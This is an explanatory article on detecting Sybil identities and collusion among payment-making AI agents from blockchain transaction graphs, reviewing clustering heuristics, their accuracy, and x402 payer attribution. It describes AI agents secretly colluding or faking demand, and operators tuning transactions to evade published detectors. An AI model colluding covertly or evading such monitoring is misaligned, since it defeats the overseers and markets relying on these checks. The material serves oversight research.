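# Detecting hidden coordination among AI agents from pseudonymous transaction graphs

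## Public ledgers, AI agents that pay, and hidden coordination

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Since at least 2024, some agents have also held money. They pay for data, software services and computing with stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep each one worth a dollar. Many of the payments are made on public blockchains, where anyone can read every transfer but no entry names the person or organisation behind it.

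Researchers studying hidden coordination try to determine how much an outsider can learn from such records. Agents that look independent may have the same owner, a seller may be posing as its own customers and reviewers, and agents with different owners may be working together against someone else. Analysts developed most of the methods before AI agents could make payments, to trace criminal proceeds and detect fake trading on cryptocurrency markets. It is still unclear how well these methods work on AI agents.

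### What a public blockchain records

A blockchain is a list of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add to it under shared rules, so no single party can rewrite an old entry. An ordinary payment entry lists a sending address, a receiving address, an amount and a time. An address is a string of characters that can hold and send funds. Marino and Juels (2026) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that creating an address takes only a pair of cryptographic keys: a public key, from which the address derives, and a private key, which authorises spending. Software can generate the pair in a fraction of a second without proof of identity, and one person can hold millions of addresses.

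This is pseudonymity, which is weaker than anonymity. An address works like a pen name, hiding the owner's identity but linking everything done under it. If an outsider learns who controls an address, perhaps because the owner posted it on a website or cashed out through an exchange that checks its customers' identity, they can link its whole history to that owner, back to the first transfer. People who want to avoid this spread their activity over many addresses or use a mixer, a service that pools deposits so that nobody can match a withdrawal directly to its deposit.

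To study the records, analysts turn them into a transaction graph. Each address becomes a node, and each transfer becomes an arrow from sender to recipient that carries an amount and a time. Here is a day's activity among five invented addresses:

| Time | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A | B | $10.00 |
| 09:01 | A | C | $10.00 |
| 09:30 | B | D | $0.50 |
| 09:31 | C | D | $0.50 |
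| 10:15 | E | D | $0.50 |
| 18:00 | D | A | $1.00 |

If B and C were empty before that morning, A is their first funder, the address that sent them their first money. B and C paid D with money from A, and in the evening D sent A exactly what they had paid, although D looks like a small shop with three customers. A rule that groups every wallet with its first funder would put A, B and C into one cluster, a set of addresses inferred to be linked. A rule that also links addresses in closed loops would add D, and neither rule would include E.

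These six rows could mean that one person owns A, B, C and D and is buying from himself. They would also appear if A were a company that gives two of its agents a daily budget, and D were an unrelated supplier that happened to buy something from the company that evening.

How far an analyst can follow particular money depends on the type of ledger. Bitcoin records coins. Someone who holds a coin of 3 and a coin of 4 and wants to pay 5 makes a transaction that consumes both and creates a coin of 5 for the payee and, ignoring fees, a coin of 2 in change, often at a new address of the payer's. An analyst can therefore trace every coin back through earlier transactions, and two coins spent in the same transaction hint at a single owner. Ethereum records account balances, as a bank does. A payment of 5 lowers one balance and raises another, with no change and usually a single sender. Once money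 has entered a balance, nothing distinguishes it from the money already there, so nobody could establish that D's evening dollar was "the same" dollar that B and C had paid. Agent payments mostly use the stablecoin USDC on ledgers that keep balances, such as Base, a network built on Ethereum's technology, so the hint from coins spent together is mostly absent.

### One purchase by an agent

The protocol behind most of the visible agent payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from a status code, 402 "Payment Required", that the web's HTTP standard had long contained and hardly anybody used. Coinbase's *x402*, the protocol's public code repository, sets out the usual order of events. For an agent that wants a weather forecast priced at a tenth of a cent, it goes like this:

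1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's web server.
2. The server replies "Payment Required" and states the price, the address to pay, and the networks and tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount to that address, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
4. The server hands the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks it. If it is valid, the server prepares the forecast.
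5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The stablecoin moves from the agent's address to the seller's.
6. The server sends the forecast, with a confirmation of the payment.

A seller can use a facilitator or deal with the blockchain directly. According to documentation from Cloudflare, which supports x402 on its own network, a facilitator never holds the buyer's funds. It can submit the buyer's payment because an older token standard, *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), lets a token holder sign a transfer and let another party submit it and pay the fee. An agent therefore needs only stablecoins in its wallet to pay.

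This convenience makes the analyst's work harder, because the address that submits the transaction is the facilitator's. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a census of x402 payments, therefore distinguishes three roles. The facilitator broadcasts the payment, the payer signs it, and the operator controls the payer's wallet. The operator may also control many other payers and some of the sellers.

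Each completed payment, or settlement, leaves little information on the ledger. The signature in step 3 covers the payee, the amount, a one-time number and an expiry date, but not the item bought. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this omission, in which a buyer signs for one item and attaches the signature to a request for another at the same price. A payment for a forecast therefore looks the same on the ledger as a payment for nothing. The web traffic in steps 1 to 4 is not recorded on the blockchain either, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that an x402 payment is indistinguishable there from any other USDC transfer that uses the same signing standard. Calling the payer an agent is also an inference, because a scheduled script produces the same record, as Hodge (2026) observes in *Who's Actually Paying?*,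 an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs.

Agents can leave two public trails, payments and registry records. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes an Ethereum standard for public registries in which agents record an identity, clients review their work, and independent validators log checks of it. A review can include proof that the reviewer paid.

### Agents and operators are different counts

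It isn't safe to assume that each paying address is one agent or that each agent is one customer. The best-known figures on how wrong the second assumption can be come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and involves no ledger. By 1 February the site reported over 1.5 million registered agents, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Two days later Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that 17,000 humans were behind them.

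The smaller number comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the cybersecurity company Wiz described how a misconfigured database had let its researchers read the site's records. One table listed just over 17,000 owners, or about one for every 88 agents.

The 17,000 figure is a count of owner accounts, and the number of people could be higher or lower. Some operators may not be counted, because linking an agent to a human operator was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). One person could also hold several owner accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 accounts on the social network X that owned agents. It found that 30.9% of them had no followers and took this as a sign of disposable accounts.

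The average of 88 agents per owner is also misleading about the typical owner. eWeek reported that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts. If those were still in the total, his accounts made up a third of it, and the other owners averaged about 59 agents each. Wiz also found no mechanism for checking that an "agent" was an AI.

Even with this uncertainty, the larger figure is not a valid count of independent participants. Moltbook was also the easy case, because outsiders could compare its list of owners with its list of agents, whereas a blockchain keeps no list of owners. Agent registries let people declare that an address is theirs, but Hodge notes that most participants don't do so and that nobody verifies the declarations that are made.

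### Common control, coordination and deception

If an analyst reports that wallets B, C and D in the example "belong together", this could mean that they have one operator, that agents of different operators are coordinating, or that somebody is being deceived. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true without being a cause for concern.

Common control of agent wallets is often harmless. A firm that runs fifty agents may give each its own wallet with a small budget to limit what a faulty agent can lose. In their census, Ling and colleagues treat the funding of many agent wallets from one treasury as ordinary and legitimate. Common control becomes harmful when the operator also owns the seller and has the fifty wallets buy from it, so that a service without customers appears to have fifty. The wallets are then Sybil identities, which are identities that one operator presents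 as independent parties. Shared funding does not always mean common control, however, because companies that manage wallets for many clients also fund them from a single treasury.

Coordination between operators is usually ordinary business. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a financial report that no single agent could produce. Agent A has agent B search for news and company filings, agent C extract the figures and agent D analyze trends, then assembles the results. If four firms owned those agents and charged for the work, the ledger would show regular payments among the same addresses in the same sequence, and a detector that looked for tight, repetitive groups would flag them.

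The harmful counterpart is collusion, which is coordination that participants conceal and that goes against the interests or rules of others. For example, several sellers' agents might agree to keep a price high. The boundary of the concept is unclear because pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices by watching the market, without exchanging messages, and then there may be no agreement to conceal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, avoids this difficulty by using "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. That usage suits work on transaction data, from which intent can't be determined.

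The ledger helps least with detecting deception, because deception depends on what somebody was led to believe. Suppose a developer tests a new service by sending it ten thousand small payments from her own wallets. A public dashboard counts them as sales, and a reader wrongly concludes that the service is popular, though nobody meant to mislead him. If the developer then shows the same payments to an investor as evidence of demand, that is fraud or close to it, but the blockchain entries are the same in both cases.

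If one operator controls both wallets in a pair, the pair cannot be a case of coordination between operators, which requires two. But common control and coordination can both produce a shared funder, matched timing or a loop of payments. Neither is deceptive if the parties are open about it, as when a firm publishes a list of its wallets. An analyst with good evidence of common control knows something about who holds the keys, but to call it fraud she would still need to know what the operator told other people.

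### Why researchers want to use the ledger

Researchers study public ledgers despite the gaps in the record, in large part because the data is accessible. Banks and card networks do not give outside researchers their customers' payments, but anyone with enough storage and patience can process a public blockchain. Of four emerging standards for agent payments that Hodge compares, x402 is the only one whose full volume is directly visible on a blockchain. The record is also permanent, so researchers can apply new methods to old payments, other teams can repeat an analysis on identical data, and an operator who makes a careless transfer cannot erase it later. The payments also involve real money, though the sums are small. Hodge counted about 198.9 million settlements worth roughly $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each.

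Openness also helps operators who want to stay hidden, because they can run a published detection method on their own wallets and adjust their transactions until it finds nothing. The ledger also shows only part of agent commerce, since purchases that agents make by card or through a chat assistant's checkout may never appear on it.

Several safety proposals would use this kind of data. Marino and Juels want to extend existing systems for detecting cryptocurrency fraud to cover harmful behaviour by agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on how human regulators monitor markets. It suggests dedicated overseers, which could themselves be AI agents, to screen prices, bids and allocations for suspiciously stable patterns. The overseers would also read the agents' messages, which a payment ledger does not contain.

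*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) contains the proposal closest to transaction-graph analysis. Tomašev and colleagues argue that human-level general intelligence may first arise in a network of less capable agents that trade skills, and that safety work should therefore cover the market as well as the individual model. Among many safeguards, they suggest searching the market's transaction network for anomalies such as circular transactions or price-fixing "between a cluster of supposedly independent agents". They offer this as a direction for development and report no test of it.

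An analyst can find circular payments from the graph alone, by checking whether a chain of payments returns to the address where it began. Price-fixing is harder to detect because the analyst must compare what different sellers charge for the same product, and an x402 settlement does not record what was bought. The analyst would have to use sources outside the blockchain to match sellers' addresses to the products they advertise.

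A larger difference between the market that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind and the existing one is how agents are identified. In theirs, no agent may trade until its cryptographic identifier is bound to its owner's verified legal identity, and the same rule applies to agents that other agents create. An overseer could look up who owned a suspicious cluster and go straight to investigating collusion. On Base or Solana, anyone can join with a new key pair, so an analyst must first work out whether "supposedly independent" agents really are independent.

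## Rules that link addresses to one owner on Bitcoin and Ethereum

Analysts have been linking addresses on Bitcoin longer than on any other blockchain. Their two main rules use the way a wallet combines coins into a payment to guess which addresses share an owner. A program then chains thousands or millions of these guesses together, so even a small error rate can make the resulting groups badly wrong.

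### Coins spent together

A wallet can spend a coin only by signing with the private key of the address that holds it. When a buyer pays 5 bitcoin out of coins of 3 and 4, as in the earlier example, her wallet makes this transaction:

| Side | Address | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Spent from | K | 3.000 |
| Spent from | L | 4.000 |
| Paid to | M | 5.000 |
| Paid to | N | 1.999 |

The missing 0.001 is the network fee. The transaction needed signatures for both K and L, so the common-input rule assigns K and L to one owner. It does not apply to M and N.

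Bitcoin's creator already noted the idea, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016). Testing it is hard because it requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who controls which address. In 2015 Jonas Nick, a master's student at ETH Zurich, exploited a weakness in a lightweight Bitcoin program to extract the addresses of 37,585 wallets, according to *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021). The common-input rule alone linked 69.34% of the addresses on average. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) cites this result in discussing what such evidence is worth in court. It also reports Harrigan and Fretter's explanation that the rule succeeds because people reuse addresses and merge coins when they could have avoided it.

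The rule that links all input addresses in a Bitcoin transaction to one owner misses any address whose owner never spends its coins alongside coins from another address. It also makes false links when several people sign one transaction. In a CoinJoin, separate owners who need not trust one another coordinate to combine their coins in a single transaction, and each signs only for their own coins. The rule then assigns all their input addresses to one owner, along with every address already linked to any of them. Analysts try to identify and exclude CoinJoins, but they miss some.

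### Finding the change

A person looking at the table above would guess that M is the seller and N is the buyer's change. Change rules turn that guess into something a program can apply, and in this example several of them agree:

- People often set round prices, while change is whatever happens to be left over. M received exactly 5 and N received 1.999.
- If 1.999 had been the price, the coin at K would have covered it and the wallet would have had no reason to spend L as well. So 5 is probably the price.
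- Many wallets create a new address for change. If N has never appeared before and M has, N is the better candidate.
- Wallet programs have habits, such as setting a lock time, the earliest point at which a transaction may enter the ledger. If the transaction that later spends N's coin has the same habits as this one, and the transaction that spends M's coin does not, N probably stayed in the buyer's wallet.

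The analyst would therefore add N to the cluster of K and L. She could be wrong if the seller charges an odd amount and creates a new address for every sale, because the first and third rules would then pick the seller's address as the buyer's change.

Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues published a widely used version of the new-address rule in 2013. In *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions*, He, He and colleagues (2021) summarise it as treating an address as change if the address has received money only once, the transaction is not a miner's reward, no output goes back to an address that the transaction spent from, and no other output address also appears only once. They judged these conditions too inaccurate and, for transactions with two outputs, also required the change to have more decimal places than the payment.

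Change rules matter because a careful user never needs to spend from two old addresses in one transaction. *The Complex Community Structure of the Bitcoin Address Correspondence Network* (Fischer, Palechor and colleagues, 2021) uses seven linking rules, six of which look for change. One follows a peeling chain, in which an owner pays a small sum out of a large coin, sends the rest to a new address, and repeats. Each transaction in the chain may have only one input, in which case the common-input rule can't link the addresses.

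### How accurate the change rules are

Bitcoin does not mark which output is the change, so researchers long had no way to score these rules on a large scale. Möser and Narayanan found a way to do so using the same users' later transactions. If the buyer in the example spends the coin at N together with another coin at K a month later, the common-input rule links N to K, which reveals that N was the change in the first transaction. An analyst can then check whether a change rule would have picked N without that later evidence.

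They searched Bitcoin's history up to June 2021 for two-output transactions whose change had been revealed this way, and found 53.41 million candidates. The largest group they removed, 15.17 million, had change addresses that earlier transactions had already exposed, so no rule was needed to identify them. They also removed transactions in which both outputs seemed to belong to the sender, and those from clusters that seemed to result from earlier false merges. They then tested 26 variants of change rules on the remaining 35.26 million transactions.

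The table gives results for seven of the rules. Each transaction in the set has one change output and one payment output, and a rule may pick either one or neither. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Rule for picking the change | Picked the change (true positive rate) | Picked the payment (false positive rate) | Share of picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less round amount, loosest variant | 46.7% | 1.2% | 97% |
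| Less round amount, strictest variant | 10.7% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Same lock-time habit | 30.7% | 0.3% | 99% |
| Smaller than every input | 30.6% | 2.6% | 92% |
| Same address type as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% | 88% |
| Same number of outputs when next spent | 28.3% | 12.9% | 69% |
| Same habit of spending unconfirmed coins | 10.0% | 6.1% | 62% |

Each rule found less than half of the change outputs, but most made few errors, and they made them on different transactions, so combining the rules helped. Möser and Narayanan trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the rules' outputs and other features of each transaction. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, it found 82% of the change outputs, compared with about 39% for a simple vote among the rules.

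These rates describe users who are easy to link, because the test set contains only people who later exposed themselves by spending coins together. In the test set, 38.9% of transactions have three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of the transactions whose change was still unknown. The "smaller than every input" rule needs at least two inputs, and it could identify a candidate in only 13.3% of the transactions with unknown change. The ground truth also depends on the common-input rule, so a false link from that rule can cause a payment to be labelled as change. Möser and Narayanan acknowledge both problems. They also checked the model on ransomware payments that other researchers had identified and on payments between labelled services, and it still nearly always ranked change above payments.

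The rates also change over time. Round amounts became a weaker clue, while wallet habits became a stronger one as Bitcoin gained more optional features. A rule calibrated on payments from 2014 could mislead an analyst about payments from 2021.

### From pairs to clusters, and from small errors to large ones

Shared ownership is transitive, so if two addresses each share an owner with a third, they share an owner with each other. An analyst who has linked K to L and L to N therefore puts all three in one cluster, although no rule compared K with N directly. If the owner later spends the coin at N together with one at a new address, O, then O joins the cluster too. The usual program starts with each address in its own cluster and merges two clusters whenever a rule links any member of one to any member of the other.

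Because links are transitive, missing one often does little harm, as another chain of transactions often connects the same addresses. False links are much more damaging. A single false link between two clusters of 1,000 addresses each creates a million false pairs, and correct evidence elsewhere can't separate them because the program only merges clusters.

The chance of a false link also grows with the number of transactions. Suppose a change rule mistakes a payment for change in 0.5% of transactions, about the rate Möser and Narayanan measured for some middle variants of the round-amount rule. If the customers of two exchanges have paid each other 1,000 times and the errors are independent, the chance that the rule falsely merges the exchanges at least once is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. With an error rate of 0.044%, the chance would be 36% after 1,000 payments and 99% after 10,000.

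Real errors are not independent. An exchange with an unusual way of paying out will repeatedly cause errors in the same rule, while another exchange may never cause any. The formula gives the right order of magnitude for a typical pair, but its result will be far too high for some pairs and far too low for others.

Möser and Narayanan saw the effect in their own data. They applied their model to about 310 million transactions and accepted a change prediction only when the model gave it a probability of at least 99%, which corresponds to that false positive rate of 0.044%. Merging on these predictions produced one cluster of 223.9 million addresses, which contained 113 of the 273 services they could identify from public labels. The older Meiklejohn rule, run without manual corrections, did worse. Its largest cluster had 298.4 million addresses and contained 177 labelled clusters.

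To prevent false merges, the program also uses outputs that the model confidently classifies as payments. If such an output goes from cluster X to cluster Y, the program records that X and Y have different owners and blocks any later merge between them. This blocked 413,608 merges and left only seven cases in which two labelled services were merged. Raising the false positive rate to 0.1% increased the number of such cases to 12, and raising it to 1% increased the number to 60.

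The remedy treats a payment as evidence that payer and payee are different people. This is reasonable for exchanges, but it would be a problem in a search for fake demand. An operator who buys from himself makes payments between his own wallets, and a program with this constraint would treat those wallets as belonging to different people.

### Looking for bad merges with a neural network

*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) presents a newer method, which looks for places where clusters built by the rules should be split. A graph neural network takes a graph of addresses and transfers and turns each address into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It computes the embedding from the address's own record, such as how much it has sent and when it was active, and from information about its neighbours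 and their neighbours.

During training the network sees an address x, a partner x⁺ from the same rule-based cluster, and several addresses x₁, x₂, … from other clusters. Training reduces this quantity:

−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, xᵢ)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is highest when they point the same way, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the quantity. The quantity is small when x is much closer to its partner than to the strangers. Addresses that the rules grouped together therefore tend to get similar embeddings, but the network cannot fit every link. If a link joined two groups with little else in common, their embeddings tend to stay apart.

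Within each cluster, the next step joins the two closest addresses, then the next closest addresses or groups, until the cluster is whole again. It records the distance at each join. If that distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the method treats the join as suspicious and splits the cluster there. In an example from Schnoering and colleagues, the last two parts of a cluster joined at a distance of 0.45, well above the threshold.

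Schnoering and colleagues tested this on 500 transactions involving addresses with known business owners, comparing pairs of addresses within each transaction. The rules alone wrongly joined addresses with different owners in 22.7% of all pairs tested, including pairs that did share an owner, and the refined clusters did so in 8.8%. Among only the pairs with different owners, false links fell from roughly 55% to 21%. The share of same-owner pairs correctly joined also fell, from about 73% to 56%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of pair, rose from 59.2% to 67.6%, where guessing would score 50%. They also rebuilt Möser and Narayanan's constrained method, which did slightly worse on this test than the rules alone.

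Two addresses that appear around the same transaction are harder to classify than two drawn at random, so these error rates would not hold for Bitcoin as a whole. They are still a concern for investigations, where suspicious pairs are usually hard to classify too.

The method did worse on CoinJoins, where every input should belong to a different person. In a test on 500 of them, the rules without any CoinJoin filter separated none of the pairs, and the refinement that had done best on business owners separated only 14.0%. The network had learned that addresses close together in the graph tend to share an owner, but addresses in a CoinJoin are very close together and have different owners. Schnoering and colleagues then added 1,000 graphs built around other CoinJoins to the training data, as examples of neighbours to keep apart, and the figure rose to 51.5%. The network could learn this exception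 because its designers had labelled examples of it, but no comparable collection exists for agents that trade closely under different owners.

### Tests against the owners' own records

Some recent tests used better ground truth, which came from the services themselves. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, obtained lists of addresses that European crypto-asset providers were legally required to report. Among the reported addresses, the common-input rule never merged two services and recovered 71% of the address pairs that belonged to the same service. One large service accounted for much of that success.

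The rule did worse when tested on whole clusters, including addresses that appeared on no provider's list. Of what it linked, 36% was correct (precision 0.36), and it linked 44% of what it should have (recall 0.44). For some services it failed almost completely. Incomplete reporting could explain part of the low precision, since an unlisted address may still belong to the provider. Even so, whether the rule appears to work depends heavily on which addresses the tester counts.

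Commercial tracing companies supplement clustering rules with labels from other sources. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) evaluated the market leader, Chainalysis, against data from three illicit services that police had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They first interviewed law enforcement staff about how they use such tools, then compared its results with the seized services' data on addresses, money flows and the roles of individual addresses. Chainalysis found between 24.54% and 94.85% of what it should have, and fewer than 0.5% of its attributions were false positives.

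*Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) reports that Chainalysis identified about 25% of BestMixer's addresses, 79% of Hansa's and 95% of Wall Street Market's, with false positive rates of 0.01%, 0.15% and 0.11%, respectively. Coverage was lowest for BestMixer, a service for obscuring where money came from.

Three services are a small sample, and Lubbertsen and colleagues found it hard to generalise when they added a second tracing company. But the pattern makes sense for a company whose customers take its findings to court, because a false accusation harms it more than a missed address. When such a tool places two wallets in one cluster, that is good evidence of a link, but placing them in different clusters is very weak evidence that they are independent. Different clusters will be the more common result in a search for Sybil identities.

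### Ethereum has neither joint inputs nor change

Ethereum records balances, so a payment leaves no change to identify, and an ordinary transfer draws on only one address. A user who wants to combine ether, Ethereum's currency, from two addresses sends it from one to the other, which looks the same as a payment to somebody else.

The common-input rule has no equivalent on Ethereum. It is strong on Bitcoin because one transaction can require signatures from several keys, which seldom happens on an account-based ledger. Ethereum analysts have to rely on people's habits and the services they use.

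The balance model does expose users in another way. Wu, McTighe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tutela*, which presents a privacy assessment tool, that it encourages people to use a few addresses for everything, so each address builds up a long history of counterparties and active hours. There may be few links to find between an ordinary user's addresses. But an operator running a thousand agents loses nothing by creating a new address for each one.

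**Reused deposit addresses.** An exchange usually gives each customer a separate address for depositing ether and forwards whatever arrives there to its main address. If two wallets send money to the same deposit address, the analyst infers that they have one owner.

Exchanges do not publish lists of deposit addresses, so the analyst has to spot them by their behaviour. Wu and colleagues look for an address that receives ether and passes on nearly the same amount to a known exchange soon afterwards. They allow a difference of up to 0.01 ether, to cover fees, and a delay of up to 3,200 blocks, or roughly half a day. Their confidence in a deposit address is

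1 − ½ (difference in amount ÷ 0.01) − ½ (delay in blocks ÷ 3,200).

An address that forwarded a deposit 320 blocks later and 0.002 ether short would score 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. The score measures how much the address behaves like a deposit address, not how likely its senders are to be one person. For example, if a seller asks her customers to pay straight into her exchange account, they will all send money to one deposit address, and the rule will treat them as one owner.

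The rule detects only one narrow kind of behaviour. Wu and colleagues report that it links most addresses to no others, and that early users of the tool had limited success finding linked addresses. They added a second method that maps each address to a point in a mathematical space, based on whom it transacts with, and returns its nearest neighbours. This method always returns a list, even for someone who owns only one address.

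**Shared funders.** An Ethereum address needs ether to pay the network fee before it can send anything. A person with many addresses often funds them all, so a shared first funder suggests a shared owner. This evidence is weak if the funder is an exchange, because an exchange's main wallets send first funds to large numbers of unrelated customers.

**Self-authorised transfers.** Token contracts on Ethereum let the holder of one address approve another address to spend their tokens. Most people approve only well-known trading contracts. If an owner approves an ordinary address with no public role, the most likely explanation is that they own that address too, because few people would let a stranger spend their tokens. The analyst must first exclude exchanges and other services, or the rule will treat all of their users as one owner.

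**Reused keys.** Bitcoin evidence can also link Ethereum addresses, because both systems derive addresses from public keys and some people use the same key on both. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026) starts from a Bitcoin cluster built with the common-input rule, collects the public keys revealed in its transactions, and computes the Ethereum addresses those keys would produce. It grouped 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 clusters this way, and 305,019 addresses on Tron, another account-based ledger, into 19,242. Two addresses derived from the same key almost certainly share an owner, but the links among different keys are only as reliable as the Bitcoin cluster they came from.

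### What is left for agent wallets

The common-input and change rules do not apply to most x402 agent payments, which are made on account-based ledgers such as Base. Better models would not help, because the random forest and the graph neural network were both trained on Bitcoin transactions in which these rules had already found links.

Reused keys could expose a careless operator who set up agents with keys once used for Bitcoin, but such reuse is unlikely for wallets whose keys a program generated recently. Looking for reused keys is more useful between Ethereum and Base, where the same key normally gives the same address, so an agent's wallet may have a longer history on the other network.

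Approvals are also less informative. An x402 signature covers only a single payment, so an ordinary purchase creates no approval for the rule to use. When an agent's wallet does have an approval, the assumption that people don't let strangers spend their tokens is less reliable, because a customer may well approve an agent that another company runs.

Deposit addresses remain useful for linking sellers. If ten supposedly competing sellers send their revenue to one exchange deposit address, they probably have one owner, or at least one company handling their money. Deposit addresses are less useful for linking buyers, whose wallets mostly spend what they receive and have less reason to send anything to an exchange. The thresholds would also need new values. A tolerance of 0.01, if measured in dollars, would be ten times the price of the tenth-of-a-cent weather forecast, so the test would accept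 almost any pair of small payments.

The shared-funding rule carries over best to x402 agents, though in a weakened form. A new Ethereum address normally needs ether for fees, and the transfer that supplies it links the new address to an older one. The facilitator pays an x402 agent's fees, so the operator never has to send the agent ether and create that link. The agent still needs stablecoins, and the transfer that supplied them is on the ledger. To use that transfer as evidence, an analyst must first identify the agent's address, because the facilitator is the sender of the agent's payment transactions.

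## Finding the real payer in an agent payment

Facilitators submit x402 payments, so an analyst who treats a transaction's sender as the payer will attribute almost all the payments to the same few companies. In the census by Ling and colleagues, 129 facilitator addresses submitted all the x402 payments counted on Base, while the money came from 491,587 other addresses.

### What the token contract records

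Suppose that B's payment of 50 cents to D, from the example of five addresses, went through a facilitator that submits transactions from an address F. F is a relaying address, and the ledger would show this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Sender of the transaction | F |
| Contract called | USDC |
| AuthorizationUsed event | authoriser B, one-time number |
| Transfer event | from B, to D, $0.50 |

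An event is an entry that a contract adds to the ledger's log as it runs. The reference code that Kim and colleagues published with the ERC-3009 standard shows why the two events can be trusted to identify the real payer. The contract first checks that the authorisation is within its time window and that its one-time number is unused. It then recovers the signer's address from the signature and stops unless the money will come from that address. After these checks, it logs AuthorizationUsed with the signer's address, then makes the transfer.

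The payer in the Transfer event must match the authoriser in the AuthorizationUsed event. For every settlement, Ling and colleagues read the payer from AuthorizationUsed and check it against Transfer. This mainly catches the analyst's own errors, because one transaction can contain several payments and a program may pair the wrong events.

The contract does not check who submits the authorisation, so anyone who holds the signed message can submit it, but the money can go only to the payee that the buyer signed for. The standard also has a variant that only the payee may submit, but *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found no use of it among the payments it attributed to x402. The study sampled 26,653 authorisations on Base from May to November 2026. Someone other than the payer or payee had submitted 99.5% of those that the study could decode and that went directly to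 the token contract.

The ledger records when a payment was submitted, not when it was signed, which matters for linking wallets by timing. The error is usually small. x402 clients make an authorisation valid for five minutes by default, and the median authorisation in the sample had 296 seconds left when it reached the ledger, so a typical payment probably arrived within seconds of being signed. About 0.6% had more than 30 days left, and whoever held those could have delayed submitting them for weeks.

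About 0.5% of payments in the sample went through Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, in which a contract collects the money and passes it on to the merchant. The AuthorizationUsed event still gives the payer, but the buyer's signature names the collecting contract as payee, so the analyst has to follow the onward transfer to find the merchant.

### Relaying addresses join strangers together

Leaving F in the transaction graph mislabels a few payments and, more harmfully, creates misleading links between payers. Suppose F submitted the payments from B, C and E, and the analyst links F to all three. E has no funder in common with B and C, but it now has a path to both through F. That path exists only because the three share a facilitator, much as customers of one shop may share a card processor.

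In the real network, this error would link most of the market together. The largest facilitator handled 63.54% of the settlements that Ling and colleagues counted on Base. They left relaying addresses out of their payment graph because these would join unrelated operators into one artificial component, a set of addresses in which a path of links connects every pair. The error would also make the facilitator look like the centre of the economy.

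Even after the relaying addresses are removed, the connected components of a payment graph do not correspond to individual owners. The census's payment graph already excludes those addresses, yet 409,360 of its 536,690 addresses belong to a single component, which accounts for 99.3% of settlements. A single customer who buys from two sellers connects them, so a path between two wallets is very weak evidence of common control.

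Counting each relaying address as a separate facilitator can also make one operator look like several competitors of similar size. Coinbase used 40 of the 129 addresses. Nine of the busiest addresses each carried between 3.24% and 3.26% of settlements, and Ling and colleagues conclude that one operator was spreading its traffic evenly over them.

### No label for x402

Recovering the payer still leaves open whether the payment had anything to do with x402, because other signed USDC transfers leave the same record. Ling and colleagues therefore treat identification as a bounding problem and compare the totals that different rules produce. Their figures cover Base for 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026:

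| What the rule counts | Number | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC transfers sent by the 5,587 addresses that ever relayed an authorisation | – | $42.3 billion |
| All AuthorizationUsed events | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
| AuthorizationUsed events relayed by 30 listed facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

The $42.3 billion includes large treasury and trading transfers that the relaying addresses sent as part of other business. Counting only transfers with an authorisation event excludes those but still includes every signed transfer, whatever its purpose. The census uses the rule that yields $44.1 million, which counts a transfer only if it has both an authorisation event and a listed facilitator.

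The last two rules give similar payment counts but very different dollar totals. Counting only payments through listed facilitators removes 2.5% of the events but 94% of the dollars. The removed events average about $204 each, while the rest average 32 cents. The 57,356 transfers of more than $1,000 make up 89% of the value of all the events. Published counts of x402 payments on Base are therefore fairly safe to compare, but a dollar total means little unless the publisher states which rule produced it. Even the $44.1 million could be off by a good deal if a listed facilitator relayed a few large transfers for some other purpose.

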